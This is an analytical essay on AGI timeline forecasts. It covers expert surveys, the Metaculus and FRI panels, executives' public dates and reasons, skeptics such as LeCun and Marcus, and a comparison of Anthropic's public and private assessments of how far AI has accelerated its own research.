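AI Impacts asks about each date in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent to one. In the fixed-probability version, respondents estimate the number of years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year version, they estimate the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

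The two versions of the question produce different curves, although they should produce the same one. In 2023, the median respondent asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said in 20 years, while the median respondent asked for the chance of its arriving within 20 years said 30%. The fitted curves reach a 50% chance in 17 years (2040) for the fixed-probability group and in 34 years (2057) for the fixed-year group. The published estimate of 2047 gives both groups equal weight because Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking is more accurate.

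People may treat the numbers in a question as a hint about what answer is sensible. Whatever the cause, the 17-year difference between answers to the two versions of the question is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still real, since both surveys used both versions and even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 answer. But the trend in these surveys deserves more trust than the dates they give.

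Before combining the answers, AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. The curve has only two parameters, so it often can't pass through all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found many such poor fits but very little effect on the combined result.

Averaging the curves has a larger effect. Suppose five people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The average is about 32%, far from all five answers. The median is 5%, close to three of them, but it would still be 5% if the two highest answers were 6% instead of 60% and 90%. Adamczewski found a similar divide in real answers about the full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, with one large group of respondents near 0% and another near 100%.

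His preferred summary uses medians and pools the questions about HLMI and full automation. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the well-known 2047 date from the same survey. He has very little confidence that medians are better than averages here, and somewhat more that pooling the two questions is an improvement.

### Tasks or occupations

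Wording changes the answer even more when the survey asks about occupations instead of tasks. The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation was 69 years in the 2023 survey. It was also more than sixty years in both earlier surveys, and it was still 56 years in the answers from December 2024.

The answers look even odder before processing. In 2023, when asked for the year by which full automation had a 50% chance, the median respondent put it 70 years away, but the median answer was only 10% when the question asked for the probability within 50 years. Adamczewski reconstructed the published method and found that the combined forecast reaches an 80% chance of full automation in 2843. That date comes from the shape of the fitted curves and from respondents who think full automation is extremely distant, rather than from anyone's view about 2843.

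Taken literally, the two medians imply that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people two generations before they can do every job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expect humanity to build such machines and then largely leave them unused. He suspected that the respondents had chosen not to think about it too hard.

Grace and colleagues offer other charitable explanations besides the differences in the questions' order and assumptions. Respondents may picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task. They may also forecast when employers will adopt the machines, although the question tells them not to. If so, the later date is partly a forecast of adoption. But thinking about a surgeon or a lorry driver may also have reminded people of difficulties they overlook when asked about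 "every task", in which case the later date is the better considered one. The survey data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Readers mostly see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only that date, one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation. The other 13 gave neither.

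### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly. When the panel started in 2025, its experts included computer scientists, people from AI companies, 68 economists, and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also included 60 superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments on world politics) and about 1,400 members of the public.

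Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

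Both years are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, so they are earlier than unconditional medians, which also account for the possibility that AGI arrives later or never. For the experts, the unconditional median is some years after 2050. If the probability of AGI by 2100 were below 50%, the unconditional median would not fall before 2100.

A forecaster can have an earlier conditional median than another and still think AGI less likely to arrive by a given date. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century but thinks that, if it does, it will probably come from the present boom, with a median of 2035. An optimist gives it a 99% chance, with a median of 2045. The sceptic's probability of AGI by 2045 is then at most 20%, while the optimist's is about 50%. Anyone who quotes 2050 or 2047 therefore needs to quote the 80% as well.

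The question also asks panelists to predict what other panelists will say. The institute uses this method because it can settle questions that have no other means of resolution, but the results are easy to misread. In an earlier round, panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average expert said 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two are different, since someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that most of the panel won't. An update to the forum post *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after criticism from the blogger titotal and others.

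An advantage of a fixed panel is that it shows whether people have changed their minds. The forum post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that a combined forecast can move because different people are forecasting. The institute can rule this out by comparing each panelist's answers over time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, a small shift that a change of panelists can't explain. Most people's ratings hardly changed, but 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

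### The AAAI survey and the need for new ideas

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. It asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

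This forecast is about whether a method will work, and it contains no date. Someone who thinks scaling will fail may expect the missing idea next year or next century, and the survey had no question about timing. The term "current approaches" is also unclear. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was new to most researchers at the time, so some respondents may have counted it as a current approach and others as the kind of new idea that was needed.

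A much weaker poll shows that researchers can believe AGI is near and still doubt that scaling will be enough to reach it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% said that reaching AGI takes a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the respondents must believe both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is here or less than about five years away. The sample is too small to show what the field as a whole believes.

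### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters can change their forecasts at any time. On a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible years. The site orders everyone's latest curves from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√*n*. It then reports the median of the curves' weighted average.

The weights heavily favour recent forecasts. With 1,900 forecasts on a question, the newest 200 would carry about 90% of the weight. This keeps the combined forecast up to date even though many people forecast once and never return. But it also lets a few hundred enthusiasts move the median in a busy month, and the median can move because different people are forecasting.

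| When | Weakly general AI | General AI, with a robot test |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The July 2026 values come from Metaculus's list of AGI questions, which showed about 1,800 forecasters for the first question and 1,900 for the second. The values predate GPT-6 Astra and METR's investigation at Anthropic.

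Sarma and colleagues say Metaculus forecasts moved from 50 years away to five, even with a robot in the test. Five is a little low, since the median for this harder question was about seven years away in August 2025, but the forecasts have clearly moved closer over the long term. They moved quite differently over the last year. The harder question's date moved 11 months later and then eight months earlier. The easier question's date moved ten months later between October and July, so the wait was still about two years, even though AI systems improved quickly by almost every measure during that period.

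One possible reason is that the easier question resolves only when someone demonstrates a system passing its four tests or a developer credibly claims that its system would pass them. AI companies have little reason to do either. Forecasters may increasingly be predicting when someone will give that demonstration or make that claim. If so, their date is no longer an estimate of when a system will be able to pass the tests, which is how most readers interpret it.

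### Whether skill carries over

AI researchers know which problems remain unsolved despite effort and which were solved recently. This knowledge should help them forecast the next few years. It is much less clear that it helps them forecast AGI, and the AI Impacts data give several reasons to doubt it.

Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Over the same period, their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and those for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Such large revisions would be hard to explain if researchers had based the distant dates on their forecasts for the tasks. It seems more likely that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed their general impression of how far away these milestones were. They may have been right to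 change it, but forming a general impression doesn't require specialist knowledge.

The respondents also seem unaware of how much they disagree. In 2023, 44% thought their view on the timing of HLMI differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, and only 10% thought it differed a lot. But among those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% answered 4% or less and another 15% answered 75% or more. Sarma and colleagues report that inside organisations, too, people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. This disagreement suggests that expertise does not settle the question.

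Grace and colleagues write that their respondents have no known unusual skill at forecasting, and that experts have often forecast poorly in their own subjects. In the AI Impacts defence of the surveys, Grace argues that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that many informed guesses are better than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to collect the answers, but not to rely on the exact year.

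Superforecasters have shown that they can put sensible probabilities on events such as elections and wars, but mostly over months or a few years and with regular feedback on their mistakes, and no one has had such feedback on AGI forecasts. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, about 30 superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, while a group of about a dozen experts gave 45.5%. By spring 2026 the order had reversed, and the superforecasters' conditional median date was three years earlier than the experts'. The two results are only loosely comparable because the questions and the people differed. But the superforecasters' 2026 forecast implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. Either they had changed their minds a great deal in under four years, or their answer depends heavily on who sets the question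 and how.

The panel also made a shorter-range forecast that can be checked against the current trend. It predicted when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's measure. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's figure stood at 3.1 hours by the end of the survey, less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. Even at the slowest of METR's three doubling times, 196 days, reaching eight hours would take about nine months. The experts were therefore forecasting a sharp slowdown, and the superforecasters a milder one. They may have had reasons, such as the shortage of long tasks in METR's suite, but forecasters who expect the trend to break this soon ought to explain why, and the medians don't include their reasons.

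### Forecasters who read one another

Averaging many forecasts cancels individual mistakes only if people make them independently. Suppose each of *n* forecasters has a typical error of σ, and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, is zero, the average of 1,900 forecasts is about 44 times as accurate as a single forecast. If ρ is 0.25, the average is only about twice as accurate, the same as averaging four independent forecasts, and adding another thousand forecasters would barely improve it.

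Nobody has measured ρ for AGI, but there are many reasons to think it is well above zero. Metaculus shows the community's median to people who are deciding what to forecast. AI Impacts asks its respondents separately, but its invitation links to its earlier surveys, so respondents can easily look up the previous forecasts. Almost everyone who follows the subject has seen METR's graph and read or heard about *AI 2027*. Respondents and forecasters are also partly self-selected, since someone who expected little progress in AI would be less likely to make a career of it, and much less likely to forecast it in their spare time.

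Surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues argue that this agreement strengthens the evidence because the three sources are independent. Their independence is doubtful, because a single striking result from METR can bring forward the dates in Kokotajlo's model, the Metaculus median and the next survey's answers, and would then look like three separate pieces of evidence.

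## The dates AI developers give in public and their reasons

Other forecasters pay close attention to what the heads of AI companies say. These executives see new models months before outsiders do, so they may know things that don't show up in surveys or trend lines. They also have to persuade investors, recruits and governments that AGI is close enough to prepare for. Most give a year or a range of years in an interview, without a probability, and they don't all mean the same thing by AGI.

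### OpenAI

In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his essay *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (three thousand days is a little over eight years). Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The same month, according to the blog enlightenedspectator, he called AGI a "very sloppy term". None of the five levels on OpenAI's own scale of progress (chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations) is labelled AGI.

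Altman then gave much nearer dates. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* reports that in July 2026 he thought AGI was very close and GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, though he conceded he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and upcoming models. In August he told TIME that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). His main reason was Astra, a then unreleased model that he expected to be OpenAI's first to invent new things in a meaningful way.

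In the same interview, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. Converting that percentage into a date requires knowing how progress is measured. If OpenAI had advanced at a constant pace since its founding in December 2015, the last 20% would take about two and a half more years. If ability doubled every year, the last 20% would take about four months.

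OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in the spring that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He expected AGI within a couple of years, in a "jagged" form that would still fail at some simple things but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He expected this because he thought OpenAI had settled the debate about how far text models can go, and he had "line of sight" to much better ones that year.

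In October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced a more specific target for a narrower milestone, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* reports their argument that models had progressed from tasks lasting seconds to tasks lasting about five hours, and that this task length was growing rapidly.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he defined it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would be able to use a computer as a remote worker does, spend days or weeks on a task without supervision, and run as millions of copies. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic made a considerably stronger claim in March 2025, when it told the White House's science office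 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. He based the early date on a decade of steady improvement as models grew, and on AI already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next model. His earliest date had moved from 2026 to early 2027 in 15 months, so it was still about a year away.

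### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's most careful public statement is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues. They find it "plausible" that by 2030 there will be a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, though they say they are highly uncertain about the date. They were deciding what safety work to start now, and for that they only needed to show that the date was plausible.

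Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran the laboratory until August 2026 and is now its chairman, has given a series of dates:

| When he spoke | What he said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by 2031 |
| About June 2026 | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 |

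Between January and October, the late end of Hassabis's forecast range for AGI moved seven years earlier, but his definition of AGI hardly changed. In January he required all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. He said current systems were "nowhere near" that, according to a transcript in Marcus (2026), *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. In October he still required the brain's full cognitive range, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He also proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

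Hassabis's reasons for moving the date are less clear than the date. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he called compute the biggest bottleneck in April, and attributes his October revision partly to progress at his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes the revision partly to better agents. The only explanation quoted from Hassabis himself is that he is "updating nearer and nearer". In April he also listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, and he has not said that anyone has since solved them. Tom's Guide adds that he acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AGI seriously, which makes his wording harder to treat as a pure forecast.

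Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg gives a probability of AGI by 2028, which he raised from 50% to 65% in November 2026, according to Inc. Russia. This changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.9:1, so he treated the new evidence as nearly twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. Legg usually forecasts what he calls minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. This is a much lower bar than matching Einstein, so he and Hassabis can give similar years for AGI and still disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability.

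Legg's revision came just after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge produced the proof with Claude, and it runs to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of successful technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a proof, had not yet recognised it.

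### xAI, Microsoft and Meta

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. He named the supply of chips and then of electricity as the main constraints. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 2025 date as missed. At Davos in January 2026, Musk gave the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, about a year later than his earlier forecast. "Smarter than any human" is difficult to test, since a system could beat everyone at mathematics and still be unable to manage a shop.

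In a December 2024 interview, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI doubted that AGI was possible on the chips then available, but thought it plausible within two to five more hardware generations, each taking 18 to 24 months. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would be able to do most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. This forecast was about white-collar work rather than AGI, so it isn't a straightforward revision of the earlier one.

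Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight, but he gave no year. BOL News' *Meta AI chief predicts superintelligence could reshape humanity by 2027* quotes no year from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, despite its headline. In his post about the Riemann proof, Wang argued that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so AI could eventually automate research and improve itself.

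### Four kinds of reasons

The four main kinds of reasons developers give for their dates are trends, planned compute, AI that does AI research, and experience with unreleased models. Each kind gets different results on the five tests for a date: a defined target, a stated mechanism, measured inputs, an error range, and success on new data.

OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 extends a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, starting from five hours. OpenAI did not say how long a task the researcher must handle. If it must handle a working year of 2,000 hours, task length has to grow 400-fold, or about 8.6 doublings. The deadline was 29 months after the announcement, which allows 102 days per doubling. At METR's fastest trend, a doubling every 89 days, AI would reach that length in time, but at METR's 131-day trend it would be about eight months late. If a month-long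 project of 160 hours is enough, only five doublings are needed, and the 131-day trend would get there about seven months early. Whether the target is met on time therefore depends more on the required task length than on which of these two trends holds.

The target is fairly well grounded in measurements, although the five-hour figure came from mathematics and programming competitions, not research. The target has no error range, but Altman did warn that OpenAI might totally fail. He also set an intermediate goal of an AI research intern by September 2026, which allows a check before 2028. OpenAI says it met that goal, by its own measurements.

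**Suleyman's 2024 forecast relies on future compute.** He suggested that AGI might take two to five more generations of chips. Two generations at 18 months each would take until the end of 2027, and five at 24 months each until the end of 2034. The intervals between chip generations are easy to check, but he did not explain why two generations might be enough or why five should be. The forecast therefore has no evidence for the number of generations AGI would need.

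*Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind that gives much better numbers. He estimates that effective compute for AI has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. Each year, chips provided about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, and training algorithms became three to six times as efficient. Together these make a fixed task 4.5 to 9 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job that now takes $1 billion of compute would cost $1,000 within ten years. But Genewein writes about what happens after AGI and gives no date for its arrival. He also accepts that scaling alone may not produce every ability needed.

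**Amodei's January 2026 forecast depends partly on AI improving AI**, through the feedback loop described earlier. He defines his target reasonably well, but he doesn't estimate the returns to research effort or how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow the work. These two factors largely determine whether the loop accelerates. The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute for these estimates, because programming is only part of a researcher's work. He also says powerful AI could be considerably further away, which leaves his range open-ended.

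Amodei has some support on the fifth test. Nine months after the essay, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. That agrees with his claim about the direction of change, but a faster pace in 2026 does not show how much more progress is needed.

Wang's version of the argument has the extra weakness of treating intellectual difficulty as a single scale, so that a machine able to do the harder thing can do the easier one. A model can use Lean to check whether each step of a proof is valid, but it has no comparable way to check whether an experiment is worth a month of a data centre's time. The agents that METR tested did badly at research that required judgement.

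**Altman's August 2026 forecast relied on an unreleased model.** His target was a system that he would consider AGI, so only he can say whether the forecast came true. He gave no range. TIME's reporter saw 16 agents divide up a research-level mathematics problem and assemble a possible proof, but outsiders could not measure or repeat the demonstration. In December he made the same kind of argument without naming AGI, saying at a conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known in the universe and that progress would accelerate again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

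Developers' private experience with their models is still evidence, and ignoring it would have been a mistake recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. thezvi thinks people should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their internal pace even before METR confirmed some of it. But this record mostly concerns what models would do within months. Developers who have used an unreleased model know more than the public about what is coming next, but they have no such experience with the models that will follow it.

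Developers' financial interests are a reason to treat their dates with caution, though they don't show that a date is wrong. According to Forbes India's *Sam Altman*, Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI early in 2026, but the company was reportedly seeking another $100 billion of investment.

### Researchers who reject near dates

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, thinks language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. He says they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world, mainly from video.

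One of his arguments is about data. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^6 ≈ 10^14 bytes

This is about as much as the text used to train a large language model, which a person could not read in thousands of lifetimes. LeCun concludes that text alone is too narrow a source. Critics answer that most of the visual data repeats what the eyes saw a moment earlier, and that children who are born blind still learn to reason. The calculation is a good reason to think vision contains a lot of information that text leaves out, but it doesn't show that the cognitive work in most definitions of AGI requires that information.

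LeCun's date is closer to the developers' than his criticism suggests. In late 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, which he said was compatible with Altman's estimate of a few thousand days. He added that it could take much longer, as such things almost always do. He has no measured rate of progress for the kind of system he thinks will succeed.

Marcus accepts Hassabis's demanding definition and predicts that AGI will not arrive this decade, which still allows for its arrival in 2031. He says language models fail when a problem differs too much from their training data, and that they do only one of the many things a mind does. R&D World reports that he favours hybrid systems with specialised parts, and that his favourite example is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of molecules. His forecast has a clear target and deadline, so it is easier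 to score than most of the developers' statements. But he gives no probability and doesn't explain how he knows that the missing abilities will take more than a few years.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He defined AGI roughly as a system that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person, though for practical purposes he limited this to knowledge work. He said agents still could not learn continually or use computers reliably, and lacked much of the general competence they needed. He expected researchers to solve these problems, and said his estimate of a decade was a feeling based on about 15 years in the field.

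Karpathy based a more specific argument on his experience of self-driving cars at Tesla. Going from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as reaching the first 90%, and so did each further nine. An agent that has to complete 20 steps in a row finishes 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, 82% of the time at 99%, and 98% of the time at 99.9%. An agent that gives an impressive demonstration may therefore need several more nines before an employer can leave it unsupervised. Karpathy did not measure how long each nine takes for agents, and the pace may have changed. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since.

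None of the three supports a date better than the developers do. Their evidence about which abilities are missing is stronger, and Hassabis's list from April overlaps heavily with theirs. The main disagreement is over how long those abilities will take to develop. Hassabis now expects them in two or three years, and Karpathy expected about ten. Neither has published a calculation that would help readers choose between the two estimates.

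### Whether AGI already exists

Some executives say AGI has already arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in spring 2026 that it had been achieved, but he was referring to an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His example is far too narrow to meet the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work.

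Brockman made a more serious claim when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

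Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These scores alone don't show whether it outperforms people at most paid work, because that requires human results on the same tasks. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that OpenAI left out one of its own benchmarks of economic work, which would have been among the most relevant evidence under its Charter.

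Astra earned its most celebrated score on the ARC Prize Foundation's games, but the Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. People who define AGI less strictly, for example as doing many computer tasks about as well as a typical person, can reasonably say that Astra meets their definition or comes close. Hassabis uses a stricter definition, and seven weeks after Astra's launch he still put AGI two to three years away.

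## Developers' technical assessments compared with their public statements

Executives can give a date for AGI in an interview without explaining how they arrived at it. Their companies also publish test results, and sometimes measurements of how much AI helps with their own research. These publications seldom contain dates, but readers can use them to check whether a company's researchers describe the same progress as its leaders do.

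### What outsiders can see

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card reporting its tests. The card mainly addresses whether the model is safe enough to release, so the developer tests for particular dangerous abilities and compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards.

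Cards normally leave out models that the company is still training or using only in-house. This omission can be large. When METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026, it learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. The Indian Express attributes the recent gains to these models.

Companies also choose which internal measurements to publish and when. Staff survey results also depend on who answers. Companies don't control leaks and court records, but leakers and lawyers choose what to release, usually because it embarrasses somebody or helps one side of a dispute.

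Developers may have full internal forecasts of AGI, but probably none is public. The data Anthropic shared with METR included forecasts of a future model's performance, according to thezvi. METR's full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages long before the redactions described earlier.

METR had raised a similar problem in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a private supplement from Anthropic, which included an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research. METR judged that the public report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before it could fully automate the work.

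### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index on 17 September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.
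- **AL5:** AI notices a problem, decides what to do about it, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use, all without a person.

By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

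Anthropic used Claude to rate the work from Slack messages and other records. It acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. AL3 and AL4 differ in how closely a person directed the task, which a Slack thread may not show. About 64% of the work was at AL3, so if Claude had rated a tenth of that work one level higher, the index would have risen by six points. Generous rating is unlikely to explain the whole increase, however, because if Claude applied the same standard to the February records, it would have found more than 1% there too, unless very little work was at AL3 then.

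The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, so the same 26% share of work led by Claude is compatible with different research speeds. If that work took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the old time and go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also halved the time for the work on which it collaborates, research would take 42% of the old time and go 2.4 times as fast.

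Some forecasters have extrapolated from the index. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. But the two published values, 1% and 26%, fit very different curves. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2028, an S-shaped curve reaches 90% around February 2027, and growth at a constant percentage rate reaches 100% by mid-November 2026. Even at 100%, a person would still supervise every task, because AL4 requires it.

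### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

Five days before Anthropic published the index, Dario Amodei described AI progress as "drastically faster" in an essay calling on the industry to slow down. On 22 September Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration. Amodei set no figure for "drastically", so he might apply the word to a 50% increase, which would be well short of twofold.

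The card was checking a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching its safeguards to its models' abilities. The threshold is for "dramatic" acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself, and in recent documents Anthropic has treated this as roughly a doubling. Its statements over the year follow one another closely:

| 2026 | Source | Statement about AI's effect on progress |
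|---|---|---|
| April | system card, Mythos Preview | gains above the old trend, but not because of AI-accelerated research |
| July | system card, Opus 5 | threshold not crossed |
| August | risk report, public version | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | risk report, private version | central estimate just below 2 |
| 12 September | Amodei | "drastically faster" |
| 22 September | system card, Opus 5.5 | no sustained doubling; at least 1.5 times |
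| Autumn | system card, Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR | 1.9 times overall, mostly because of AI |

The two versions of Anthropic's August risk report allow the most direct comparison, because both address the same question at the same time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differ. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

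The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Someone who read only the public version might have thought there was little chance that AI had already doubled the pace of research. The private wording suggests the chance was below 50%, but perhaps not far below. The internal view was more bullish than the public one here, although people usually suspect companies of exaggerating in public.

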